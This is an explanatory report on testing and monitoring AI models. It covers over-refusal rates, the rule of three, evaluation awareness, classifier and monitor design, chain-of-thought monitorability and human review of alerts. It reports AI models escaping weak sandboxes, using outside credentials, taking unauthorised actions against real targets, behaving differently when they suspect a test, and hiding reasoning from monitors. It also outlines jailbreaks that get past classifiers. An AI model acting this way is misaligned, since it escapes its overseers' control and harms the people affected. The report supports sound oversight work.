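To detect over-refusal, testers use harmless prompts that share words or topics with harmful ones. The result is useful only alongside the refusal rate on harmful prompts, since it is easy to improve one by worsening the other. For example, in the agent tests where Opus 5.5 refused the fewest malicious requests, it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The drop in blocked requests is consistent with Anthropic's view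 but isn't evidence for it. Anthropic also runs classifiers outside the model, so the number of blocked requests doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

### When later training undoes it

Many firms fine-tune an existing model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of their own examples, such as past conversations with customers. This changes the same weights that the earlier safety training adjusted.

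Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, though less. The second result matters more to an honest firm, which might weaken its model's safety training without including anything objectionable in the data.

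A safety test result therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A firm that fine-tunes a model should rerun the original tests and report the results from before and after. If it cites only the system card, in which the original developer reports its tests of a new model, the firm is describing a different model from the one its customers use. When a model's weights are published, the developer's results do not cover copies that other people later modify.

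### The dispute over "helpful, harmless, honest"

All of these tests depend on somebody knowing what counts as a failure. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and these criteria spread through the industry. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that feedback has improved language models but argue that it is "deeply insufficient" for safety, largely because of problems that a more accurate reward model would not fix.

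Much of their case concerns how loosely developers define the three words. In an early paper on the method, Anthropic's researchers said that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves. Raters then apply their own habits. In one experiment cited in the critique, they treated factual errors more leniently than short answers or bad grammar. They also have a reason to guess what a mostly American employer wants, so even an internationally varied group may give fairly uniform ratings. Any values the model absorbs are those of particular people at a particular time, and somebody has to decide when to update them.

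"Harmless" is also hard to judge, because raters usually choose the less harmful of two answers, and both may be bad. They also judge answers out of context, though harm often depends on the setting. The same text about a lethal dose can be useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone in despair.

When training for honesty, raters can penalise only the falsehoods they notice. Training can also teach a model to write "I'm not sure" because raters like the phrase, without making it more common beside wrong answers than right ones. The critique's claim that language models cannot reason is less convincing. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

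Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues propose keeping feedback training as one part of a design that also covers institutions and procedures. They draw on system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in aircraft, medical devices and similar systems. Its practitioners ask who will use a system, what surrounds it and which institutions will respond when it fails. Nancy Leveson, who works in the field, describes a "curse of flexibility", in which software can do so many things that nobody can specify everything it should and should not do. A general-purpose chatbot is an extreme case of this problem.

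Developers can reply that harmful answers have become measurably rarer, as the Safe RLHF results showed. More recent evidence suggests that safeguards as a whole have also improved. In December 2025 the British government reported, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

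Progress is uneven, however. According to its system card, Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single messages slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. The largest recent change is in how often agents reach outside their sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Pogorelec reports that in test scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026.

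Both sides make valid points, mostly about different questions. The developers' figures show that answers their graders call harmful have become rarer on their test prompts. The critics ask whether those graders and prompts capture the harm that matters. Someone assessing a firm can use both by asking for the failure rates, then asking who defined a failure and for which users, languages and settings.

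### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the invented assistant's owner runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failures. This sounds excellent. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean result in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A rate is hard to reconcile with the result if it would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

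p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the statistical "rule of three" lets its owner rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. A service with 1,000,000 conversations a day could still have about 1,000 failures daily.

| Tests, all without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
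| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 1,000. A single failure would have raised the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000. If an owner corrected that failure and reran the same 3,000 prompts, a clean result would mostly show that the correction worked on those prompts.

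The result also depends on which conversations the owner samples. A random sample of 3,000 would probably miss every user who seeks serious harm, so the test would usually come out clean even if the model helped all 100 of them. To test for misuse, the owner needs 3,000 harmful requests. If those were a random sample of what harmful users send, a clean result would limit those users' successes to about one every ten days, because the limit of 1 in 1,000 would apply to only 100 requests a day.

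Test results also depend on how reliably the grader detects failures. If the person or model grading the tests misses half of all failures, 3,000 clean results rule out only failure rates above 2 in 1,000. Automated graders do miss failures, as the classifier in the work on "certifiable" training did.

Firms and researchers often don't report such uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

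### Whether the tests resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the model will face, which they rarely are. Staff write the prompts they can think of, often in English and as a single message. Some published prompts end up in later training data, so models are tested on prompts they were trained on. Users also change what they do with a product after its release.

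An average failure rate is unreliable when attackers are involved, because they can keep trying until something works. An attacker who finds a reliable wording can reuse it or post it online. A model that failed on one prompt in 1,000 last week may fail on most harmful requests this week because most of them now use that wording.

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that testers fix the number of attempts in advance and report it, along with the model version and the method of judging answers. A claim that a model "resisted 99% of attacks" means little without these details. Testers can make the ordinary conversations in a test more realistic by sampling them from actual use, if the firm's privacy rules let it keep them. For attacks, the best substitute is probably to give skilled outsiders plenty of time and a reward for success.

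### Whether the model behaves the same when tested

Even if the tests match real use in every other respect, the rule of three fails if the model notices that it is being tested and acts on it. Such evaluation awareness doesn't require a plan to deceive. Artificial scenarios tend to be tidy and to offer an obvious temptation, and training may have taught the model that careful behaviour earns a reward in such settings.

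Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour by Mythos 5.2 as low, and the fall in sandbox violations from 39% to 3.1% seems to support the rating. But Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an independent commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepts the "low" rating but complains that such judgements ultimately rest on "vibes".

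Anthropic also looked for awareness of being tested that the model did not put into words. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of its automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the figures come with almost no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

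The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found an even higher rate of suspicion by a different measure. In 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) deals mainly with what such changes mean for monitors, but the changes also undermine pre-release tests.

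Suppose that the invented assistant's model recognises 96% of its tests, never fails those, and never suspects a test in real use. Only 120 of the 3,000 clean tests are then evidence of how it behaves in real use. The rule of three gives a limit of 3/120, or 2.5%, which allows 25,000 failures a day instead of 1,000. This is a deliberately bad case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and one that does believe it may behave no differently, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude in its constitution.

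Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI gave Mythos 5 in July 2026 with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A firm therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

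In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these incidents came to light.

Newer models have behaved better in similar tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models notice they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Testers could help settle this by giving a model the same tasks in two versions, one obviously artificial and one built from real files and requests, and comparing how often it suspects a test and how often it fails in each. If the model fails about equally often in both, the newer models' better results deserve more trust. If it fails more often in the realistic version, the firm should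 report that version's failure rate, not the artificial version's.

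## Monitoring a model in use

A monitor checks the conversations people actually have with a model, including attacks that no tester thought of before release. To run one, a firm decides what to detect, what the monitor reads, what score raises an alert, and what an alert triggers. It then measures how many cases the monitor misses and updates it as models and users change. The main obstacle is that harmful conversations are so rare that most alerts are false, even from an accurate monitor.

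### What to look for and what to read

A monitor needs a written definition of what it should flag. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), which covers agents, mentions mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. A public chatbot also needs monitoring for harmful requests from users. These two kinds of problem usually need separate monitors, because a request for poison and a wrongly deleted database have almost nothing in common as text.

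In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic gives an unusually detailed account of how it writes such definitions. The team began with a list of restricted topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training wrote conversations on each topic. The team then translated and reworded these, combined them with known jailbreaks, and trained its classifiers on the results. Including permitted topics helps to limit wrongful refusals, since a classifier trained only on weapons questions could learn to flag chemistry in general. When a new threat appears, the firm can edit the list and generate new examples.

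The choice of what the monitor reads determines which harms it can detect at all.

| What the monitor reads | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Openly harmful requests, before the model answers | Requests broken into harmless-looking pieces |
| The model's answer | Dangerous instructions, however the user obtained them | Answers in coded language that only the question explains |
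| The whole exchange | Most of what either half reveals alone | Harm spread over several conversations |
| An agent's actions | Deleted files, unexpected logins | Harmful steps that resemble ordinary work |
| Written reasoning | Plans, before the agent acts on them | Plans that the model does not write down |
| An account's history | Repeated attempts, slow escalation | Users who keep opening new accounts |

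A firm can combine several of these, but each addition costs computing time and exposes more of what users write.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Most monitors give each conversation a score, and the firm picks the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent people. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, they allowed the classifiers to add at most half a percentage point to the rate of wrongful refusals.

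Most of a monitor's alerts can be false even if it rarely flags harmless conversations. Suppose the invented assistant's monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Each day it catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 5,000 of the other 999,900. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore 90 out of about 5,090, or 1.8%.

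The calculation is easier to follow with odds:

odds that an alert is correct = odds before the alert × (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

Before any alert, the odds that a conversation is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies these odds by 0.90/0.005, or 180, which raises them to only about 1 to 56. For half of its alerts to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only 90 conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.009%.

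The same monitor has much higher precision where harm is more common. On a test set in which half the conversations are harmful, 99.4% of its alerts would be correct. A firm could truthfully advertise that figure even if 98% of the product's alerts in real use were wrong. Readers of a precision claim should therefore ask for the base rate behind it, or for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

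### What a second stage costs

A common remedy is to send every alert to a slower, more accurate monitor before anyone acts on it. Suppose this second stage keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 2% of the false ones. That leaves 81 of the 90 true alerts and 100 of the 5,000 false ones. Precision rises to 45%, and the firm has 181 alerts to deal with instead of 5,090.

The second stage also dismisses nine harmful conversations a day that the first stage had caught. The first stage had already missed 10, so the daily total missed almost doubles, to 19. A firm that reports only the improvement in precision omits this increase.

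The firm can recover some of the loss by making the first stage more sensitive, since a flag there leads only to another check. For example, a lower threshold might let the first stage catch 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flag 5% of the rest.

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 10 |
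| Both stages | 81 | 100 | 45% | 19 |
| Both stages, with a more sensitive first stage | 89 | 1,000 | 8% | 11 |

The number of false alerts in the last row is probably too high, because many of the extra conversations would be borderline cases that a better monitor could easily dismiss. The firm still has to choose between missing harm and wrongly flagging users.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a real example. It originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a two-stage classifier decides which actions to block. The blog gu-log (2026) reports the company's test results. On 10,000 real actions, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of missed cases, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases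 in which the agent had overstepped, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

The second stage therefore cut false alarms about 21-fold and roughly tripled the misses. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an unflattering number that is more useful to a customer than the 0.4%.

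### Blocking at once or reviewing afterwards

An alert can stop an answer, restrict an account, or queue the conversation for a person to read. These responses differ mainly in whether the firm acts before or after the harm.

Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier to block harmful answers in real time. It updates its score with every token the model writes and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. This can keep dangerous instructions from reaching the user, but the classifier has to judge an answer from its opening words and use little enough computing power to run on all traffic. Innocent users also see a refusal whenever there is a false alarm. The developers trained a later version on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word would be less likely to cut off a harmless answer.

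The software around the classifier can also fail. During testing, one attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the success to a programming error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens, enough for a short paragraph, after the classifier had flagged the answer. A firm should therefore test the whole product, not only the classifier.

Reviewing conversations afterwards leaves time for a slower model to read each one in full and compare it with others from the same account. By then, however, the user has the answer, and an agent may already have deleted files. The firm must also keep conversations at least until the review is finished.

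Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a review of this kind. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm each had done from 0 to 10. A score of 0 meant a change the user could fully reverse, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Grading severity is a good idea because a simple count of incidents would give an overwritten scratch file the same weight as a leaked codebase. But the review covered only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to this use of their data, so it missed any harm that the safety systems had overlooked.

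Blocking suits harm that is severe, hard to reverse and recognisable from the text itself, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. Later review suits harm that appears only as a pattern, such as when a user asks harmless questions about one named person every day for a month. A firm that handles both kinds of harm needs both methods. It should say which harms it only reviews, because monitoring does not prevent the first offence in those cases.

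### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

Before trying to make their prototype practical, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An estimated 183 took an active part, spending about 4,700 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for a commercial product.

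The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much closer to a usable product. The team tested it on 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts that used techniques held out of training. The system blocked 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without, even though the model had been through ordinary safety training. This is strong evidence that monitoring adds protection beyond that of training alone, at least against jailbreaks of this kind.

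The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. For the invented assistant, an increase of 0.38 points would mean 3,800 more refusals a day.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that attackers later found. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a longer, innocent text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. These attacks also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the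 classifiers this way may therefore receive faulty instructions, though the gap between the two results suggests that a cleverer attack could reduce accuracy less.

The main change in the new system was to read each answer together with the question that produced it. To save money, the developers also added a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's internal activity while it writes. The model has already done most of the computing, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The final score combines the results of both.

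In December 2025 the team ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, which would be 500 a day for the invented assistant, and used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. Human attackers made about 198,000 attempts to get past it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, which let them get answers to more than five of eight test questions, but no technique that got answers to all eight.

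These are good results, but two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 2025 system covered different topics and guarded another model. Their own version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like improvement is modest. Two of their intermediate designs also refused less than the final one.

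The evidence on robustness is based on very few discoveries. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous generation in 695,000 attempts, and one in the new system in 198,000. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would find about four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system is probably harder to break, but one more discovery would have doubled its measured rate.

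Experts outside the paid programme used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, which no participant in the programme had done.

### Finding what the monitor missed

A firm can count false alarms by checking its alerts, but misses are harder to count because they raise no alert. The invented assistant's first-stage monitor leaves about 995,000 conversations a day unflagged, and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer would have to read about 300,000 of these at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation.

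Firms therefore usually test the monitor on cases they already know are harmful. AISI did this with a monitor that looks for models cheating in its evaluations. Staff found examples of cheating by hand, ran the monitor on them, and estimated its miss rate from the share it missed. They still treated the monitor's later counts as a minimum, because it might miss kinds of cheating that staff had also missed.

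A firm with two monitors can also use each to estimate how much the other misses. Suppose a second monitor, which works differently, finds 80 harmful conversations in a day, and people confirm them. If the original monitor had flagged 72 of those 80, its catch rate is probably about 90%. This works only if the monitors' mistakes are unrelated. If both miss the same disguised conversations, the estimated catch rate will be too high. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between their probe's scores and a separate classifier's than between the scores of two separate classifiers. A classifier is therefore better paired with a probe than with another classifier, both for catching attacks and for estimating misses.

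The firm should use confirmed misses in the next round of training, except for some it keeps for testing. It also needs to repeat the measurements when it changes the underlying model. A probe reads the internal activity of one particular model, so a new model needs a new probe, and the old miss rate no longer applies.

### Watching for changes in ability

Most of this monitoring is meant to catch rare, serious harm, but ordinary quality can also decline without anyone noticing. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) consider how hospitals should watch for such a decline.

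Hospitals already monitor older kinds of medical AI, such as models that predict sepsis. Such a model is trained on one task with data from one group of patients, so its accuracy predictably falls as the patients change, and the hospital checks it on that task. A language model isn't trained for any particular hospital task, and its performance can change for other reasons, including a new prompt, outdated medical knowledge, or an unannounced update from the supplier. It may also do dozens of jobs, too many for staff to monitor one by one.

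Kellogg and colleagues propose instead monitoring abilities that several tasks share, such as summarising or translating. They imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Each task occasionally produces a summary with something missing, but too rarely to raise concern. When staff pool the results from all three tasks, they see that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and shortening the input fixes the problem in all three.

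Pooling counts across tasks makes a small rise in faults easier to detect. Suppose three tasks each normally produce 10 faulty summaries a month, and one month each produces 15. For a single task, chance alone would produce 15 or more about one month in 12, so a sensible manager would ignore it. But the total for all three tasks is 45 instead of the usual 30, and chance alone would produce 45 or more less than once in 100 months.

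Kellogg and colleagues argue for their proposal with examples but do not report a trial. They recommend that a second model grade most outputs and that people review the cases it flags. False alarms matter less here than in a search for dangerous users. If the grading model wrongly flags a steady 2% of good summaries, a rise in the total number of flags still shows that something has changed. The grading model can also change, so staff need to check it regularly against human judgements. For very high-risk uses, Kellogg and colleagues expect hospitals will still have to monitor each task separately.

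### Whether written reasoning stays readable

The most informative thing to monitor in agents has been the text that a model writes while it works. Copying a password file is ambiguous on its own, but not if the agent first writes that it needs the passwords to get around a restriction. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text gave developers an unusual opportunity to spot an intention to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity might not last.

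The early evidence was encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that, in almost every setting studied, monitors did substantially better with a model's written reasoning than with its actions and final answers alone. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which would make it hard for them to hide a plan.

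By the end of the year the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. A model that can solve problems without writing anything down leaves the monitor nothing to read, and a model that can control what its reasoning contains could leave out the incriminating part. Better text prediction and some design changes improve the ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

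This is awkward for self-regulation because the pressures come from ordinary progress. A firm can make its monitor worse just by training a better model, without doing anything careless.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without written working. The best model tested earlier had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on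 how often models do this without being told to.

Reading only an agent's actions is not a full substitute for reading its reasoning as well. In simulated tests, recent models escaped weakly protected sandboxes unnoticed more often than earlier ones, although the monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

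Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's final output. It made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and it also helped with models they had not degraded. This training involves no monitor, whereas punishing a model whenever a monitor finds something bad in its reasoning risks teaching it to write more innocently while behaving the same. OpenAI's earlier work suggests another option, since a smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one and be easier to monitor. This takes more computation, which a firm that cares about oversight could accept for its riskiest tasks.

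Any claim that a firm monitors its agents' reasoning needs to include a date and a model version. The firm can plant known misbehaviour in test tasks and measure how much of it the monitor catches with the reasoning visible and with it hidden. If the gap between the two catch rates shrinks from one model to the next, the reasoning is helping the monitor less, and the firm needs to monitor actions better or restrict what the agent can access.

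### Models and users out of reach

This monitoring works only when conversations pass through the developer's own systems. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot see how it is used. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but users can run the model without it.

Illegally reselling access to a commercial model leaves a less complete gap in monitoring, because the text may still reach the developer's servers, where a classifier can scan it. But many customers share one account, so its history no longer shows what any one person has done. If the developer bans the account, it stops the reseller for a while but learns little about the customers.

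These gaps matter in practice. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency linked the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new abilities. Better monitors at the leading firms would not stop attackers using open models, and would only partly address illegal resale.

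Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reaches a similar view after rating 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Major providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them, but Ansari finds that this readiness holds only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its built-in safeguards, although controls on the surrounding platform may survive. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, but this limit follows from how the technology works. A firm cannot make up for it just by watching its remaining users more closely, because, as Ansari points out, monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

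The gap can make a firm's figures look better. Suppose 40 of the invented assistant's 100 dangerous users get tired of refusals and download an open model. The first-stage monitor still catches 90% of harmful conversations, but it now misses 6 a day instead of 10. The firm can truthfully report a 40% fall in missed cases, even though the 40 users who left are putting the same questions to a model that nobody is monitoring.

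## Human review of alerts and approval of actions

Firms let software decide how to respond to some alerts, as when a classifier cuts off an answer, and give the harder decisions to people. They also ask people to approve an agent's actions in advance. The two jobs have little in common. Trained employees review alerts, usually after the conversation has ended, and have to judge what a stranger meant. Approving an agent's actions usually falls to the user, who wants the task finished and has a few seconds to judge the next step.

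### From an alert to a decision

OpenAI has described how it handles signs of violence in enough detail for another firm to copy. The procedure below adds a warning step from the company's work against child abuse.

1. Read the alert in context. The reviewer looks at the flagged messages, the conversation around them and the account's earlier behaviour. A paragraph about a shooting may come from a novelist, and often only the rest of the conversation shows it.
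2. Ask whether the user broke a rule and, separately, whether anyone is in danger. A man who writes that he is afraid he will hurt his brother may have broken no rule at all.
3. Dismiss the alert if the answer to both questions is no.
4. Warn the user if the breach is one that a warning might stop. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes a warning for people who look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI removes the conversation, pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours and points the user towards help. Repeated violations can lead to longer pauses, then to closure of the account or a report to the authorities.
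5. Ban the user for a serious breach. OpenAI disables the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal.
6. Escalate the case if it suggests serious harm outside the chat. Investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to others.

The third step needs the most checking because a wrongly banned user can appeal, while a dangerous user has no reason to complain when a reviewer mistakenly dismisses an alert about them. A second reviewer should therefore reread a random sample of dismissals without knowing who made them.

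### How many reviewers the alerts need

The invented assistant's first-stage monitor raises 5,090 alerts a day. At three minutes each, they take about 255 hours to read. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day can read 120 alerts, so the firm needs 43 reviewers. The two-stage monitor raises 181 alerts a day, which take nine hours to read, so two reviewers are enough.

| Arrangement | Alerts a day | Hours of reading | Reviewers on duty | Harmful conversations that reach a reviewer |
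|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 5,090 | 255 | 43 | 90 |
| Both stages | 181 | 9 | 2 | 81 |
| Both stages, with a more sensitive first stage | 1,089 | 54 | 10 | 89 |

The third arrangement brings eight more harmful conversations a day to reviewers than the second, and needs eight more reviewers. Whether the extra reviewers are worth paying for depends on what the conversations are about. These figures assume that each reviewer works seven days a week. If reviewers work five days a week, 43 posts require about 60 employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

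Three minutes is long enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm but not to read months of an account's history. If 18 of the 181 alerts each need a further hour, those 18 take up two-thirds of the reading time, and the firm needs five reviewers instead of two.

Outsiders can use this arithmetic to check a firm's claim that trained staff review every alert. At a firm with 5,090 alerts a day and ten reviewers, each alert gets about 42 seconds.

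Better classifiers reduce reviewers' workload at lower cost than hiring more staff. OpenAI estimates that its new image classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. The outcomes of flags still vary between firms. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another partner, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

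Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of the 81 harmful conversations that reach them under the two-stage arrangement, they act on 73. Of the original 100 harmful conversations, the first stage misses 10, the second stage 9 and the reviewers 8. The reviewers' misses are the easiest to find because they are among about 108 dismissals a day. A second reader who checks 20 of these dismissals at random has about a four in five chance of coming across at least one of the missed conversations.

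Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's work. With the first stage alone, a reviewer sees about two real cases among 120 alerts, so someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time. The firm should instead mix known harmful conversations into the queue and count how many each reviewer catches.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police. The case is the best-documented example of a firm detecting a dangerous user and deciding what to do.

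OpenAI described its handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy. In June 2025 the company's automated system detected the shooter's account. Staff considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. According to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026), the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning".

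How the company reached that decision is less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees took part in the discussion and that management decided not to call the police. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that the company rejected two recommendations to refer the account, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI maintains that its reviewers found nothing that met the threshold. Both accounts may be accurate, since staff can recommend a referral that the written criteria don't support.

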